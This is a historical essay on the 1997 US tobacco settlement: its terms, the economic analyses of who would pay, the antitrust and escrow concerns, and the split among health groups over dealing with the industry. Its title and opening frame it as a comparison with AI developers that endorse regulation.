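# Splits in Tobacco Control over Deals with the Tobacco Industry, and the Comparison with AI Developers Who Endorse Regulation

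## Tobacco control groups, the industry and the law before 1997

American health groups split twice over whether to accept tobacco rules that cigarette companies had helped write. They split first over the global settlement, a 20 June 1997 agreement between the companies, state attorneys general and private lawyers. It needed an act of Congress to take effect, and the Senate bill that began as a way to implement it failed in 1998. They split again over the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 (the 2009 Act), which gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported that law, while its rivals called it anti-competitive. A similar question now arises in artificial intelligence, where some frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) endorse regulation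 of their own industry.

### The cigarette companies

Five companies made more than 99 percent of the cigarettes that Americans bought in the mid-1990s. Philip Morris had 48 percent of the $45 billion market, largely because of its Marlboro brand, according to the Federal Trade Commission staff report *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Industry Settlement* (1997). R.J. Reynolds had 25 percent, Brown & Williamson 17, Lorillard about 8 and Liggett about 2. More than a hundred small manufacturers and importers shared the rest.

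Economists call this an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each sets its prices with the others in mind. Because smokers were addicted, the companies could profit by raising prices together. The staff cited estimates of the price elasticity of demand of around -0.4, which means that a 10 percent rise in price cuts sales by only about 4 percent. New firms rarely established themselves. Yearly consumption had fallen from 4,345 cigarettes per head in 1963 to 2,505 in 1996, which made the market unattractive to them, and limits on advertising did the most harm to companies whose brands were not yet known.

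The five companies did not always have the same interests. On 2 April 1993, "Marlboro Friday", Philip Morris cut the price of its premium brands by about 20 percent and raised the price of its discount ones. Discount brands had just held over 40 percent of the market, but their share soon fell below 30 percent as smokers returned to premium brands. A company with nearly half the market and the strongest brand could gain from a change that hurt its competitors, and much of the later argument about the 2009 Act was based on that possibility.

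### The health groups

Tobacco control got its size and respectability from three national charities, the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. The Cancer Society was by far the richest. According to Nathanson's *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (1999), its budget was $347 million in 1990, while the Lung Association's had never passed $92 million. In 1952 the Cancer Society's volunteers began the fieldwork for a study of death rates among nearly 188,000 men, which helped establish that smokers died sooner. The Society still mostly kept to health education until the early 1980s, which Nathanson attributes to conservative leadership and a reluctance to put its other interests at risk.

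Smaller groups took up the political work. Action on Smoking and Health, which the lawyer John Banzhaf founded in 1967, brought cases before federal regulators and had no local branches. Clara Gouin, a Maryland environmental campaigner whose father had died of lung cancer at 57, started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP) in 1971 with friends from her church and neighbourhood. The local lung association lent them a mimeograph machine and a mailing list. GASP consisted almost entirely of local chapters, and by 1974 it had 56 in the United States. Gouin's own budget never went above $10,000 a year.

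The California chapters narrowly lost two statewide campaigns for smoking restrictions, in 1978 and 1980, and concluded that the industry's money had less influence in city councils than in statewide campaigns. They became Californians for Nonsmokers' Rights and then, in 1986, Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, was the most prominent academic in this wing and co-wrote an early account of its shift from handing out leaflets to pursuing legislation. By 1993 more than 500 communities had some form of smoking rule, and almost all of these rules were less than fifteen years old.

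That record made local activists wary of Congress, and especially of preemption, in which a federal rule bars states or cities from making their own rules on the same matter. The federal labelling law of 1965 required a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped any state from demanding a stronger one. Congress renewed that bar when it banned broadcast advertising of cigarettes, and between 1966 and 1976 it exempted tobacco from five general laws on consumer safety and hazardous substances. Campaigners who had won in Berkeley had good reason to fear a national bill, even one that looked strong at first.

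Relations between the charities and the activists had been bad before. Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998) describe an earlier period when medical organisations concentrated on education, research and help with quitting while grassroots groups pursued legislation, and the antagonism between them hampered both. Relations had improved by the late 1980s. Nathanson, writing about the same history, thinks the groups complemented each other even when they quarrelled, because the charities supplied authority and money, which the volunteers lacked, and the volunteers took political risks that the charities would not.

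The last of the main organisations was the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, better known as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. It began in 1996 with a $20 million grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005). An earlier Chronicle article put the total from foundations and health charities at $33 million. The Campaign's executive vice president, Matthew Myers, was an experienced lawyer whom other advocates respected, and he became the central figure in both splits. The Campaign's advertisements presented smoking as a threat to children. This was politically safe, but some advocates disliked it as policy, a point for which Nathanson cites Glantz (1996).

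### Lawsuits and documents

For forty years the tobacco companies had almost never lost in court. Morriss (2008), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Televangelists*, divides the private suits into three waves. In the first, which began in 1954, lawyers brought more than a hundred cases for smokers, and the companies won by arguing that smokers knew the habit might be dangerous. In the second, from 1983, the plaintiffs had better medical evidence, but the government's warning labels strengthened the defence that smokers had accepted the risk. The third wave began in 1992 and brought in lawyers who had grown rich on asbestos cases. About 60 firms agreed to pay $100,000 a year each to fund a single suit on behalf of all addicted smokers in the country, but a federal appeals court refused to let it proceed as a class action.

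The old defence that smokers had accepted the risk did not work against the state suits, because the plaintiffs were state governments that had paid to treat sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Michael Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, filed the first such case on 23 May 1994. He worked with Richard Scruggs, an asbestos lawyer and former law school classmate, and flew around the country in Scruggs's jet to recruit other attorneys general. Minnesota sued that August and added charges of fraud and antitrust conspiracy. By the end of 1997, 41 states had filed, according to Bloch and colleagues.

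The strength of these cases is disputed, and the two main accounts come from interested parties. Morriss, writing in the magazine of a free-market think tank, argues that the legal theories were weak and that the states' lawyers always meant to force a settlement, since a trial would have exposed the weakness. Bloch and two colleagues write that opponents of a deal believed the courts had begun to turn against the industry. One of those colleagues, Richard Daynard, had helped to coordinate the plaintiffs' lawyers. On either account, the companies were under pressure. The six largest were spending $600 million a year on legal bills by 1997, the suits were holding down their share prices, and a loss to one state would have encouraged all the others.

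The companies' internal papers made them more likely to lose in court. Plaintiffs' lawyers in the second wave obtained some through discovery, and whistleblowers leaked others. In 1994 an anonymous sender delivered thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson to Glantz, whose university later put them online. Company executives had denied before Congress that their product was addictive or harmful. Nathanson notes that doctors had known for years that nicotine was addictive, and that the industry was hurt by proof that the companies had known it too. The Minnesota case later forced the disclosure of millions more documents.

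By 1996 the companies were ready to talk in secret with several attorneys general and some of the class action lawyers. They wanted liability protection, meaning any legal limit on suits against them, from a ban on class actions to a yearly cap on damages. Under a cap, a company that lost a hundred cases in one year would pay no more than a fixed sum that year, whatever the juries had awarded. Critics called all such limits "immunity."

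### The FDA's claim of authority

The companies also faced a change of position at the FDA, which had always said that it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. Under its commissioner, David Kessler, the agency proposed a tobacco rule on 11 August 1995. It received more than 700,000 comments, its most ever on any subject, and issued the final rule on 28 August 1996.

The FDA based its legal argument on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine alters mood and sustains addiction, so the agency classed it as a drug and the cigarette as a device for delivering it. Cigarette makers advertised no medical benefit, which made it harder to show that they intended these effects. The agency argued that the effects were so well known that manufacturers must intend them, that most people smoked to get them, and that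 the companies' own research and conduct showed they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine.

The rule concerned minors. The FDA had found that 82 percent of adult smokers tried their first cigarette before they were 18, and reasoned that people who do not start young seldom start later. It therefore prohibited sales to anyone under 18 and required shops to check the photo identification of buyers under 27. It banned free samples, limited vending machines to adults-only premises, and barred outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Most print advertisements would have to be black text on a white page. Companies would no longer be allowed to put cigarette brand names on T-shirts or use them to sponsor sports and concerts.

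Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in the case, which FindLaw reproduces, a federal district court in North Carolina held in 1997 that the FDA had authority over tobacco. The court upheld the rules on sales and labels but rejected those on advertising and promotion as beyond the agency's powers over devices. It also suspended the rules it had upheld, except the ban on sales to minors, while the case went to appeal. So in the year of the global settlement, the companies could not count on defeating the FDA's claim to authority.

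They did defeat it, but only after the settlement had collapsed. An appeals court ruled against the FDA in 1998, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. First, the Act requires the FDA to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, and the agency had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If cigarettes came under the Act, the FDA would have to ban them, which Congress plainly did not want. Second, Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 while the FDA was denying that it had any authority over tobacco, and had repeatedly rejected bills to grant that authority. The majority did not doubt the harm, but held that an agency needs a grant of power from Congress however serious the problem, so anyone who wanted the FDA to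 regulate cigarettes now had to get a law passed. Philip Morris had fought the rule all the way to the Supreme Court, but according to Barker's *Thank You for Regulating*, it began to seek FDA regulation a month before the decision.

### Why a company may want regulation

Two ideas recur in explanations of such a change. Regulatory capture means shaping a law or an agency to serve the industry more than the public. Barker's example is a 2007 Institute of Medicine report that criticised the FDA for pursuing fast drug approvals, which help manufacturers, at the expense of safety. Raising rivals' costs means backing a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. For example, Federal Trade Commission staff calculated that a company that stayed out of the global settlement would pay almost 50 percent more a year than if it had joined.

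The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but readers have linked the two ever since. The historian Gabriel Kolko had already made a similar case about the railroads. In Barker's summary, railroad executives at first resisted federal control, came to see it as inevitable, and then worked to shape it, so that the commission Congress created in 1887 helped them while it satisfied an angry public. In 1983, Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such laws gain support. In his example, Baptists support closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for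 a day.

Morriss finds this pattern in the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising. In 1967 Banzhaf persuaded federal regulators to make stations carry free anti-smoking messages alongside cigarette commercials, and consumption per head fell by 5.7 percent in three years. The industry then got Congress to ban all broadcast cigarette advertising from 1971. The free messages disappeared with the commercials, the companies saved an advertising bill that had reached $200 million in 1969, and new brands lost their quickest way of becoming known. Consumption was back at its 1967 level by 1973, though it soon began a slower decline.

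These theories explain why a company may want to be regulated. They do not show that any given law is bad, because a rule can favour large firms and still do more good than harm. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) says that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses. Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, takes a similar view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs far more than a small innovator can easily afford, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business, yet both sets of rules may have protected the public better.

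## The June 1997 settlement: its terms and who would have paid

### The talks

The secret talks between the companies and the states' lawyers became public in the summer of 1996, and tobacco control advocates were united in condemning them. The negotiators resumed talks in secret, now seeking a single agreement that would give the industry broad protection from lawsuits in return for money and public health measures. According to Bloch and colleagues, the public learned in April 1997 that the talks had expanded beyond the states' Medicaid suits.

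The four largest cigarette companies took part. Besides the pressure of the lawsuits, the economists Bulow and Klemperer (1998), in *The Tobacco Deal*, point to new leadership at Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. They measured that pressure by subtracting the value of the food and foreign cigarette businesses of Reynolds's parent company from its market value in March 1997. That left about $1 billion for the American cigarette business, including its lawsuits, which was less than that business expected to earn in the rest of the year. Liggett, the smallest of the five main companies, had added to the pressure in 1996 by settling with five states and handing over internal documents. President Bill Clinton (1997), in *Statement on the Proposed Tobacco Agreement*, credited the FDA's rule and the North Carolina ruling that upheld the agency's authority.

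Two groups of lawyers who did not trust each other negotiated with the industry. One represented the attorneys general, led by Michael Moore of Mississippi. The other, the Castano group, had brought the failed national class action and was now filing similar suits state by state. Richard Scruggs, on the states' side, was the brother-in-law of Trent Lott, the Republican leader of the Senate. Perhaps to offset that connection, the Castano group recruited Hillary Clinton's brother, Hugh Rodham, who had never tried a major case. On 9 June the White House aide Bruce Lindsey (1997) told President Clinton in a memo that the negotiators had made substantial progress and had at least one issue left to settle.

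Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids joined the second round as an adviser to the attorneys general. When this came out in April, he and the Campaign's president, William Novelli, defended the decision in *Statement* (Novelli and Myers 1997). They wrote that they wanted to express the views of the public health community and to prevent any weakening of the FDA's rule or authority. They had consulted the leaders of the Cancer Society, the Heart Association, the Lung Association, the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics, and they promised that the public health community would review any proposal.

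These consultations did not give Myers a mandate. In May the Lung Association, one of the five groups, passed a resolution against any deal that went beyond the states' Medicaid suits. In *The Great Tobacco Bailout*, a hostile account from July 1997, Weissman reports that colleagues had begged Myers to stay out of the talks. They had also begged Lonnie Bristow, a past president of the American Medical Association who joined later. According to Bloch and colleagues, most advocates thought it was wrong to negotiate secretly with the industry at all. Some objected that nobody could represent such a varied movement, and some predicted, correctly, that outsiders would take Myers's presence as the movement's approval. His defenders replied that advocates could not stop the talks and that a capable lawyer should argue for public health in them.

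At a Washington hotel on 20 June 1997, Moore announced the settlement, calling it "the most historic public health achievement in history". Novelli, Bristow and Myers spoke after the attorneys general. Steven Parrish of Philip Morris held a separate press conference and called the proposal "a bitter pill", in footage that the documentary series Frontline later broadcast. Investors seemed to disagree, since tobacco shares had risen 15 percent as word of the talks leaked.

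### The exchange

The agreement was a proposal for a federal law, which the parties would supplement with a contract and court decrees. Its main terms were as follows.

| The companies would accept | The companies would receive |
|---|---|
| Payments of $368.5 billion over 25 years | An end to the state suits and the pending class actions |
| No outdoor advertising, sponsorship, branded clothing, cartoons or human figures | A ban on future class actions |
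| FDA authority over their products, but no power to eliminate nicotine for at least 12 years | No punitive damages for past conduct |
| Surcharges of up to $2 billion a year if underage smoking did not fall by 30 percent in five years, 50 percent in seven and 60 percent in ten | A yearly cap on damages, set at 33 percent of that year's industry payment |
| Release of internal health research, and the closure of the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research | An antitrust exemption for joint action to reduce youth smoking |

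The headline sum consisted of $10 billion at signing, payments of $8.5, $9.5, $11.5 and $14 billion in the first four years, and then 21 payments of $15 billion each. The total depended on Americans continuing to buy as many cigarettes as before. The money would reimburse the states and pay for health programmes, including $500 million a year for advertising against smoking and at least $1 billion a year to help smokers quit. The attorneys general proposed $75 million a year for ten years for sports and other events that lost their tobacco sponsors.

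Smokers could still sue individually for compensation, but the cap would make these suits cheap for the industry. Once the yearly payment reached $15 billion, the companies would pay at most about $5 billion a year in judgments and settlements, and any excess would carry over to later years. They could also deduct 80 percent of what they paid to smokers from their payment to the governments, so the suits would add only about $1 billion to their total payments in a year at the cap. Without class actions or punitive damages, few lawyers would have had reason to take on such expensive cases. Weissman quotes a Wall Street analyst who called the result "virtual immunity".

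Under the agreement, as given in the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Text* (1997), the FDA could for at least twelve years order companies to reduce nicotine gradually but not to remove it. The agency would have to show, in a formal rulemaking subject to court review, that a change would significantly reduce health risks, was technically feasible, and would not create significant demand for contraband. After twelve years it could eliminate nicotine, but it would have to phase the change in and wait at least two years before starting, to give Congress time to intervene.

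*A Public Health Analysis of the Proposed Resolution*, a detailed critique of the deal, argues that these hurdles would have reduced powers that the FDA already had. That was a fair reading of the law after the North Carolina ruling, but the Supreme Court took those powers away in 2000. Even conditional authority would have been a large gain over what the agency had after that.

The critics had a stronger case against the surcharge for youth smoking, known as the "look-back" penalty. The companies would pay $80 million for each percentage point by which they missed a target. The penalty was capped at $2 billion, or about 8 cents a pack, and they could recover up to three quarters of it by proving that they had obeyed the law and taken all reasonable steps. It would also fall on the whole industry, so a company that stopped attracting teenagers would share the cost with one that did not. *A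 Public Health Analysis of the Proposed Resolution* adds that the targets covered only teenagers who smoked daily. Three quarters of smokers had tried a cigarette by 14, but three quarters did not smoke daily until they were 18, when they were too old to count toward the targets.

The deal would preempt state law in some areas but not others. States and cities could still raise tobacco taxes, restrict sales and pass stricter rules on indoor smoking. Labels and most advertising would remain a federal matter, and a state that wanted its own manufacturing standards would need an exemption. The limits on lawsuits would also override state law, because most of the suits relied on state rules about fraud, consumer protection and antitrust.

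### Why the deal needed Congress

According to Bulow and Klemperer, the parties went to Congress because a contract could settle their own lawsuits but could not bind companies that had refused to sign, take away the rights of smokers who had not yet sued, or exempt the parties from antitrust law. When a U.S. House committee examined the liability terms, one of its concerns was the rights of people who had taken no part in the settlement and would receive nothing directly from it.

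The contract and the decrees were meant to protect several advertising limits that might have violated the First Amendment if Congress had simply imposed them. In the decrees, the companies would waive any constitutional objection, and the limits would remain enforceable even if a court struck down the same provisions in the law. This was the strongest practical reason to seek the industry's consent, because Congress could not secure such a waiver by passing a law the companies opposed.

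### Why smokers would have paid

The yearly payments would rise or fall in proportion to sales. If Americans bought 20 percent fewer cigarettes than in 1996, a $15 billion payment would fall to $12 billion. A $15 billion payment comes to 62 cents a pack when divided among the 24.2 billion packs in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff's calculations, and the amount per pack would stay the same however many packs the industry sold.

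Jane Gravelle, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, also arrived at 62 cents. Gravelle (1998), in *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement*, explains why a payment of this kind works like a tax. Each extra pack costs the company another 62 cents, so it raises its price, as it would if the government taxed each pack. With a fixed sum, the company owes the same amount whatever it sells. If it has already chosen its most profitable price, it gains nothing by changing it, so the shareholders bear the loss. The $10 billion due at signing was a fixed sum, which the companies would tentatively divide according to their stock market value. The rest of the money depended on sales.

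Past tax increases support this analysis. Studies that the FTC staff reviewed found that cigarette prices rose by 102 percent of federal tax increases between 1955 and 1990, and by 103 to 127 percent of state increases. When Congress raised the federal tax by 8 cents in 1983, the retail price rose by 16 cents. The settlement itself provided for prices to reflect the payments, so that higher prices would discourage young people from smoking.

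Gravelle expected total consumption to fall by about 12 percent. Some recent research suggested that the number of teenage smokers would fall by about 17 percent, well short of the look-back targets. The newest studies pointed to a smaller effect. The cost would weigh most on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income on tobacco. Existing taxes of about 50 cents a pack took more than 5 percent of income from the poorest families that smoked, and the settlement would have more than doubled the charge per pack.

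Critics also objected that the payments were tax-deductible. Weissman estimated that taxpayers would cover about 40 percent, reducing the industry's cost from $368.5 billion to about $221 billion. That estimate is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the companies would recover the money from smokers. If they raised the price of a pack by 62 cents and paid out 62 cents, their taxable profit on it would not change. Gravelle calculated that without the deduction, the price would have to rise by 95 cents to cover both the payment and the extra income tax. On that reasoning, the deduction mainly protected smokers from a steeper increase.

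### A billion dollars against thirteen

Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the payments would cost the companies about $1 billion a year in lost profit and bring governments about $13 billion. The payments would add 62 cents to the price of a pack, which was about $2, an increase of 31 percent. With a price elasticity of -0.4, sales would fall by 0.4 × 31, or about 12 percent. The industry sold 24 billion packs a year, so it would sell about 2.9 billion fewer. At a profit of 33 cents a pack, it would lose just under $1 billion. Governments would collect 62 cents on each of the remaining 21 billion packs, or about $13 billion.

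Lower receipts from existing taxes would offset part of the $13 billion. Cigarette taxes would bring in less as sales fell, and income tax receipts would drop because smokers would have less to spend on other things. Bulow and Klemperer estimated the net gain to federal and state governments at about $8 billion a year.

They say their most important assumption is that profit per pack would stay at 33 cents. If the companies passed on less than the full 62 cents, they would lose more. If they passed on 110 percent, or 68 cents, their profits would probably rise. On the same figures, sales would fall to about 20.7 billion packs, but profit per pack would increase to about 39 cents, for a total of $8.1 billion instead of $7.9 billion. The studies of past taxes put the likely outcome close to the point where profits would change from falling to rising.

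The settlement would still have cost the industry money. Bulow and Klemperer estimated that the $10 billion due at signing was equivalent to about another $1 billion a year, and that individual suits would cost at most $1 billion more. The total came to perhaps 40 percent of what the companies would have been worth without any lawsuits. But investors were already valuing the companies as if lawsuits might wipe out their entire worth. One Wall Street firm thought a comprehensive settlement was worth $75 to $100 billion to Philip Morris alone.

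Bulow and Klemperer call the arrangement collusive. They estimate that a monopolist would have charged between $4.34 and $6.67 a pack, depending on how demand behaves at high prices, and cigarettes sold for far less than that. No company could raise its price towards that level alone without losing customers to the others. Under the deal, the companies would all raise prices together and use the proceeds to buy legal protection. Smokers, in whose name the class action lawyers had sued, would have lost out.

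To show where such bargains could lead, the two economists designed a more profitable one. They raised the charge to $1.10 a pack but exempted 10 percent of each company's earlier sales. Lower sales would cost the industry $1.6 billion, but the exemption would give back $2.6 billion and governments would still collect about $17 billion, so every party to the deal would gain. The economists thought the parties spoke of "settlement payments" instead of taxes for political reasons. The attorneys general could claim a victory over the industry, the lawyers could seek a percentage as their fee, and the companies could appear to suffer.

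### The FTC staff study

On 1 August 1997 three members of Congress asked the FTC, which enforces antitrust law, how the settlement would affect prices and profits. The commissioners voted 4-0 to release their staff's study that September. Chairman Robert Pitofsky stressed that the study took no position on whether a modified settlement would be in the public interest, according to an FTC press release.

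The staff started from a price of $1.90 and a profit of 32 cents a pack, and the same elasticity of -0.4. They assumed that smoking would decline by 0.6 percent a year for other reasons, and that the companies would save 5 cents a pack on advertising and lawyers. This left 57 cents of new costs to recover. The staff then varied the price-increase ratio, their term for the rise in price divided by the rise in cost. At 100 percent, companies recover only their costs. Ratios of 125 and 200 percent represent cases in which the settlement makes it easier for them to raise prices together. The results below cover 25 years and are in billions of 1997 dollars. They are present values, which count later money for less.

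| Case | Price per pack in 2002 | Industry profit after tax | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No settlement | $2.05 | 59 | 222 |
| Ratio of 100 percent | $2.47 | 49 | 322 |
| Ratio of 125 percent | $2.61 | 65 | 329 |
| Ratio of 200 percent | $3.04 | 105 | 355 |

With no increase in coordination, the industry would give up $10 billion in profit in exchange for liability protection. With more coordination, it could get the protection and also earn more than before. Compared with the 100 percent case, it would gain $16 billion at a ratio of 125 percent and $56 billion at 200 percent ($36 billion and $123 billion before discounting). The staff offered these figures as illustrations and called the highest case uncertain, but it had a precedent in the 1983 tax increase, which produced a ratio of exactly 200 percent.

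The companies would keep about two thirds of any gain from coordinated price rises. The charge per pack did not depend on the price, so governments would receive no more from it when companies raised prices further. Governments' share of the gain would come from the 35 percent corporate income tax and from a clause that restored part of the payment if profits grew, and it would shrink as lower sales reduced cigarette tax receipts. If smokers became more sensitive to price as prices rose, with an elasticity of -0.8 in the highest case, the industry would still gain $41 billion while governments would lose $22 billion.

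The staff also estimated that the settlement payments would total about $242 billion over the period, not the headline $368.5 billion. The total was lower partly because fewer cigarettes would be sold each year, and partly because a provision in that summer's budget law credited a new federal cigarette tax of up to 15 cents a pack against the payments. Both houses of Congress had already voted to repeal that provision.

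### The antitrust exemption

The exemption would have allowed manufacturers to "jointly confer, coordinate or act in concert" to achieve the settlement's goals on youth smoking. One of those goals was a higher price, so the companies might have claimed a right to agree on prices. They would have needed the Justice Department's approval for a general plan, but not for specific actions under it.

Pitofsky took the Commission's objections to a Senate antitrust subcommittee on 29 October. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (1997) answers three arguments that the manufacturers had made for the exemption:

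- They might need to agree on how to pass the payments on to smokers. The Commission replied that each company could do so alone, as it had with past taxes.
- They might need to keep the advertising limits in force by private agreement if a court struck them down. The Commission thought this premature, but would accept a narrow exemption that took effect only after such a ruling and covered only those limits.
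- They might need to act together against shops that sold to minors. The Commission replied that any company could stop supplying such a shop, and that a state could revoke its licence.

Pitofsky also proposed that if Congress wanted cigarettes to cost more than the settlement required, it could simply increase the yearly payments, and the extra money would go to the public. Letting the companies coordinate prices would make cigarettes more expensive just as well, but the companies would keep most of the money. The Commission did accept that the settlement should not expose the companies to new private antitrust suits.

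### Barriers to new companies

A company that stayed out of the settlement could have sold cheaper cigarettes and advertised them more freely. To prevent this, the negotiators proposed separate rules for non-participants. Each would pay its share of the public health costs and put 150 percent of its share of the remaining payments into an escrow account, which would be available to people who won judgments against it. After 35 years the company could reclaim whatever was left, with interest. It would have no protection from lawsuits, and neither would the wholesalers and shops that handled its brands.

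The negotiators justified the escrow on the grounds that non-participants would not have paid to settle past claims, so claimants needed some assurance that they could collect. But the FTC staff thought that any company would treat money locked away for 35 years as lost. They put the disadvantage at 23.5 cents a pack from 2002, or almost 31 cents if Congress repealed the tax credit. Small manufacturers were then selling discount cigarettes for about 34 cents a pack wholesale. Bulow and Klemperer concluded that the escrow's practical purpose was to make other companies join "voluntarily".

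Potential entrants and Liggett were at risk. The advertising limits would also hinder entrants. Liggett had not joined the deal and depended on discount cigarettes. The staff regarded Liggett as one of the main checks on the industry's prices, because the larger companies could not raise theirs much further without losing customers to it. If the escrow rule raised Liggett's costs, the larger companies would have more room to raise their prices.

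The staff thought the escrow would do little harm to competition if outsiders could join later on equal terms and without a large entry fee, but the agreement did not settle whether they could. They also criticised a clause that made companies license any safer cigarette technology to the other participants at a reasonable price. The clause would help spread such technology but reduce the reward for developing it.

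### The industry's reply

On 8 October 1997 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and U.S. Tobacco sent Congress their own estimates. They predicted that the settlement would raise the price of a pack by $1.52 by 2007, roughly the $1.50 that Clinton wanted, without any increase in the payments. They also predicted lower sales and much lower profits than the FTC staff had.

The staff replied that most of the difference in price was due to inflation. The companies expected a pack to cost $3.34 in 2007. With inflation at 3 percent a year, that is $2.49 in 1997 money, a real increase of 67 cents. At 2.5 percent, the real increase is 79 cents. The staff's own estimate, including the new federal tax, was 72 cents.

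A similar error affected the profit figures, according to the FTC staff's evaluation. The companies had reworked the 200 percent case and concluded that manufacturers would receive 77 cents a pack, less than they were already getting. But they had adjusted the settlement payment for inflation, raising it from 62 to 83 cents, while leaving the retail price at $3.04 in 1997 dollars.

The companies had a better argument about fixed costs. A factory costs almost as much to run when it makes fewer cigarettes, so they claimed that losing a billion packs would cost them $640 million, not $300 million. The staff answered that exports had kept American factories busy while sales at home fell. Even on the companies' figure, losing the 2.9 billion packs that Bulow and Klemperer calculated would cost about $1.9 billion a year, far less than the $13 billion that smokers would pay.

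Other objections made little difference. The companies expected smokers to switch to discount brands, but the staff pointed out that a uniform charge per pack narrows the percentage gap between cheap and expensive cigarettes. The companies wanted to include interest on the $10 billion as well as the $10 billion itself, which would have counted the same cost twice. They did not respond to the finding that the antitrust exemption could help them raise prices by more than their costs.

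## How the health groups divided over the settlement, June 1997 to early 1998

Almost no American health group accepted the June agreement as it stood. The groups divided over whether to improve it or reject it, and above all over whether Congress should give the companies any legal protection in return for public health measures. The chairman of a U.S. House committee remarked that "you have to give up something to get something" when the committee examined the liability terms.

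### Three positions

Matthew Myers, the large charities and most of the medical societies wanted to turn the agreement into a stronger federal law. They would judge any bill as a whole, by the lives it might save, and would not rule out limited protection from liability for the tobacco companies. In October 1997 eleven organisations that took this view formed ENACT, short for Effective National Action to Control Tobacco. Its members included the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the American Medical Association (AMA).

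C. Everett Koop, a former US surgeon general, and David Kessler, who had recently left the FDA, also wanted a federal law, but a much stronger one. They thought Congress could tax and regulate cigarettes without offering the companies anything in return.

Stanton Glantz, allies of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and the groups that later formed Save Lives, Not Tobacco rejected any deal that traded away legal rights. Glantz's wing expected lobbyists to take over any reform in Washington and preferred to work in states and cities, according to a Washington Monthly review of a history of the split by the veteran advocate Michael Pertschuk. Some in that wing hoped to bankrupt the industry. Save Lives, Not Tobacco still wanted the FDA to keep its authority and Congress to raise the tax by at least $2 a pack.

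Groups could move between these positions. In August 1997 the American Medical Women's Association joined other women's groups in calling the agreement "a large and important step" that needed strengthening. By January 1998 the association belonged to Save Lives, Not Tobacco. The women's groups' comments are in the files of Clinton's domestic policy staff. Those files also hold many of the other groups' letters and press statements, along with later papers such as Reed's *Meeting with ENACT* (1998) and Wheeler's *Statement of M. Cass Wheeler* (1998).

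### From secret talks to rival coalitions

In *Tobacco Settlement*, a column written during the talks, Nader explained why Myers's secrecy mattered. The White House had told the health groups that Clinton would not approve a legislated settlement without their consent, so anyone who appeared to speak for them was valuable to the industry. Nader accused Myers of planning strategy with his colleagues while secretly meeting the companies, and of telephoning the heads of the big charities to get their Washington staff overruled. Myers denied that he represented the public health community. Nader answered that Myers could not control whether people thought he did unless he left the talks.

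Pertschuk defends Myers but concedes that Myers failed to keep important advocates informed. One activist told Pertschuk that when the Campaign was silent, Glantz "filled the void". Glantz did so with attacks in the press and by email. At one point a group linked to Nader, Battle Against Sin in Corporate Society, picketed the Campaign. It handed out flyers with pictures of Myers and the Campaign's president, William Novelli, under the words "Wanted for selling out the public's health." The protesters suggested that the Campaign expected to make millions from administering the settlement money. This was false, but Washington Monthly reports that the story lasted long after the Campaign had promised to refuse any such money.

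On 22 May 1997, a month before the agreement, members of Congress from both parties sought advice from outside the talks by asking Koop and Kessler to convene the Advisory Committee on Tobacco Policy and Public Health. The committee met three times in June, all in open session. Its members included Novelli, Myers, Pertschuk, John Banzhaf of Action on Smoking and Health, Julia Carol of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, and Richard Daynard.

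The committee published its final report on 9 July. It wanted no limits on the FDA's power over nicotine, a ban on smoking in all workplaces and much higher tobacco taxes. Its targets for cutting underage smoking matched the agreement's after five and seven years and were slightly higher after ten, but they began in the second year. The committee also wanted uncapped penalties for missing them, applied to each company separately as far as possible.

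The committee was less clear on liability. Koop and Kessler wrote in the introduction that they were not recommending how to handle lawsuits or compensation for past injuries. Fifteen pages later, one of the committee's task forces insisted that "all currently available avenues of litigation" must remain open. Supporters of the settlement could therefore welcome the introduction's approach and still back a deal. Novelli and Myers praised the committee's work on the day it came out and hoped that it and the proposed settlement would together lead to a national programme.

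The three national charities had already responded differently to the agreement. On 20 June the Lung Association called it "premature and wrong". The Cancer Society was encouraged by the agreement's health provisions but wanted a full review before taking a position. On 15 July the Heart Association praised measures that health groups "could not have thought possible just months ago", but objected to the limits on the FDA and to any immunity for past crimes.

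On 31 July, the AMA said it would support a law based on the agreement if Congress gave the FDA the same authority over tobacco that it had over other drugs and devices, and made the companies' penalties for missing youth smoking targets much harsher. The charge for each percentage point missed would rise from $80 million to as much as $423 million, and the $2 billion cap would be removed. Neither of these essential changes affected the companies' protection from lawsuits. The AMA treated that protection as the reason to demand more in return.

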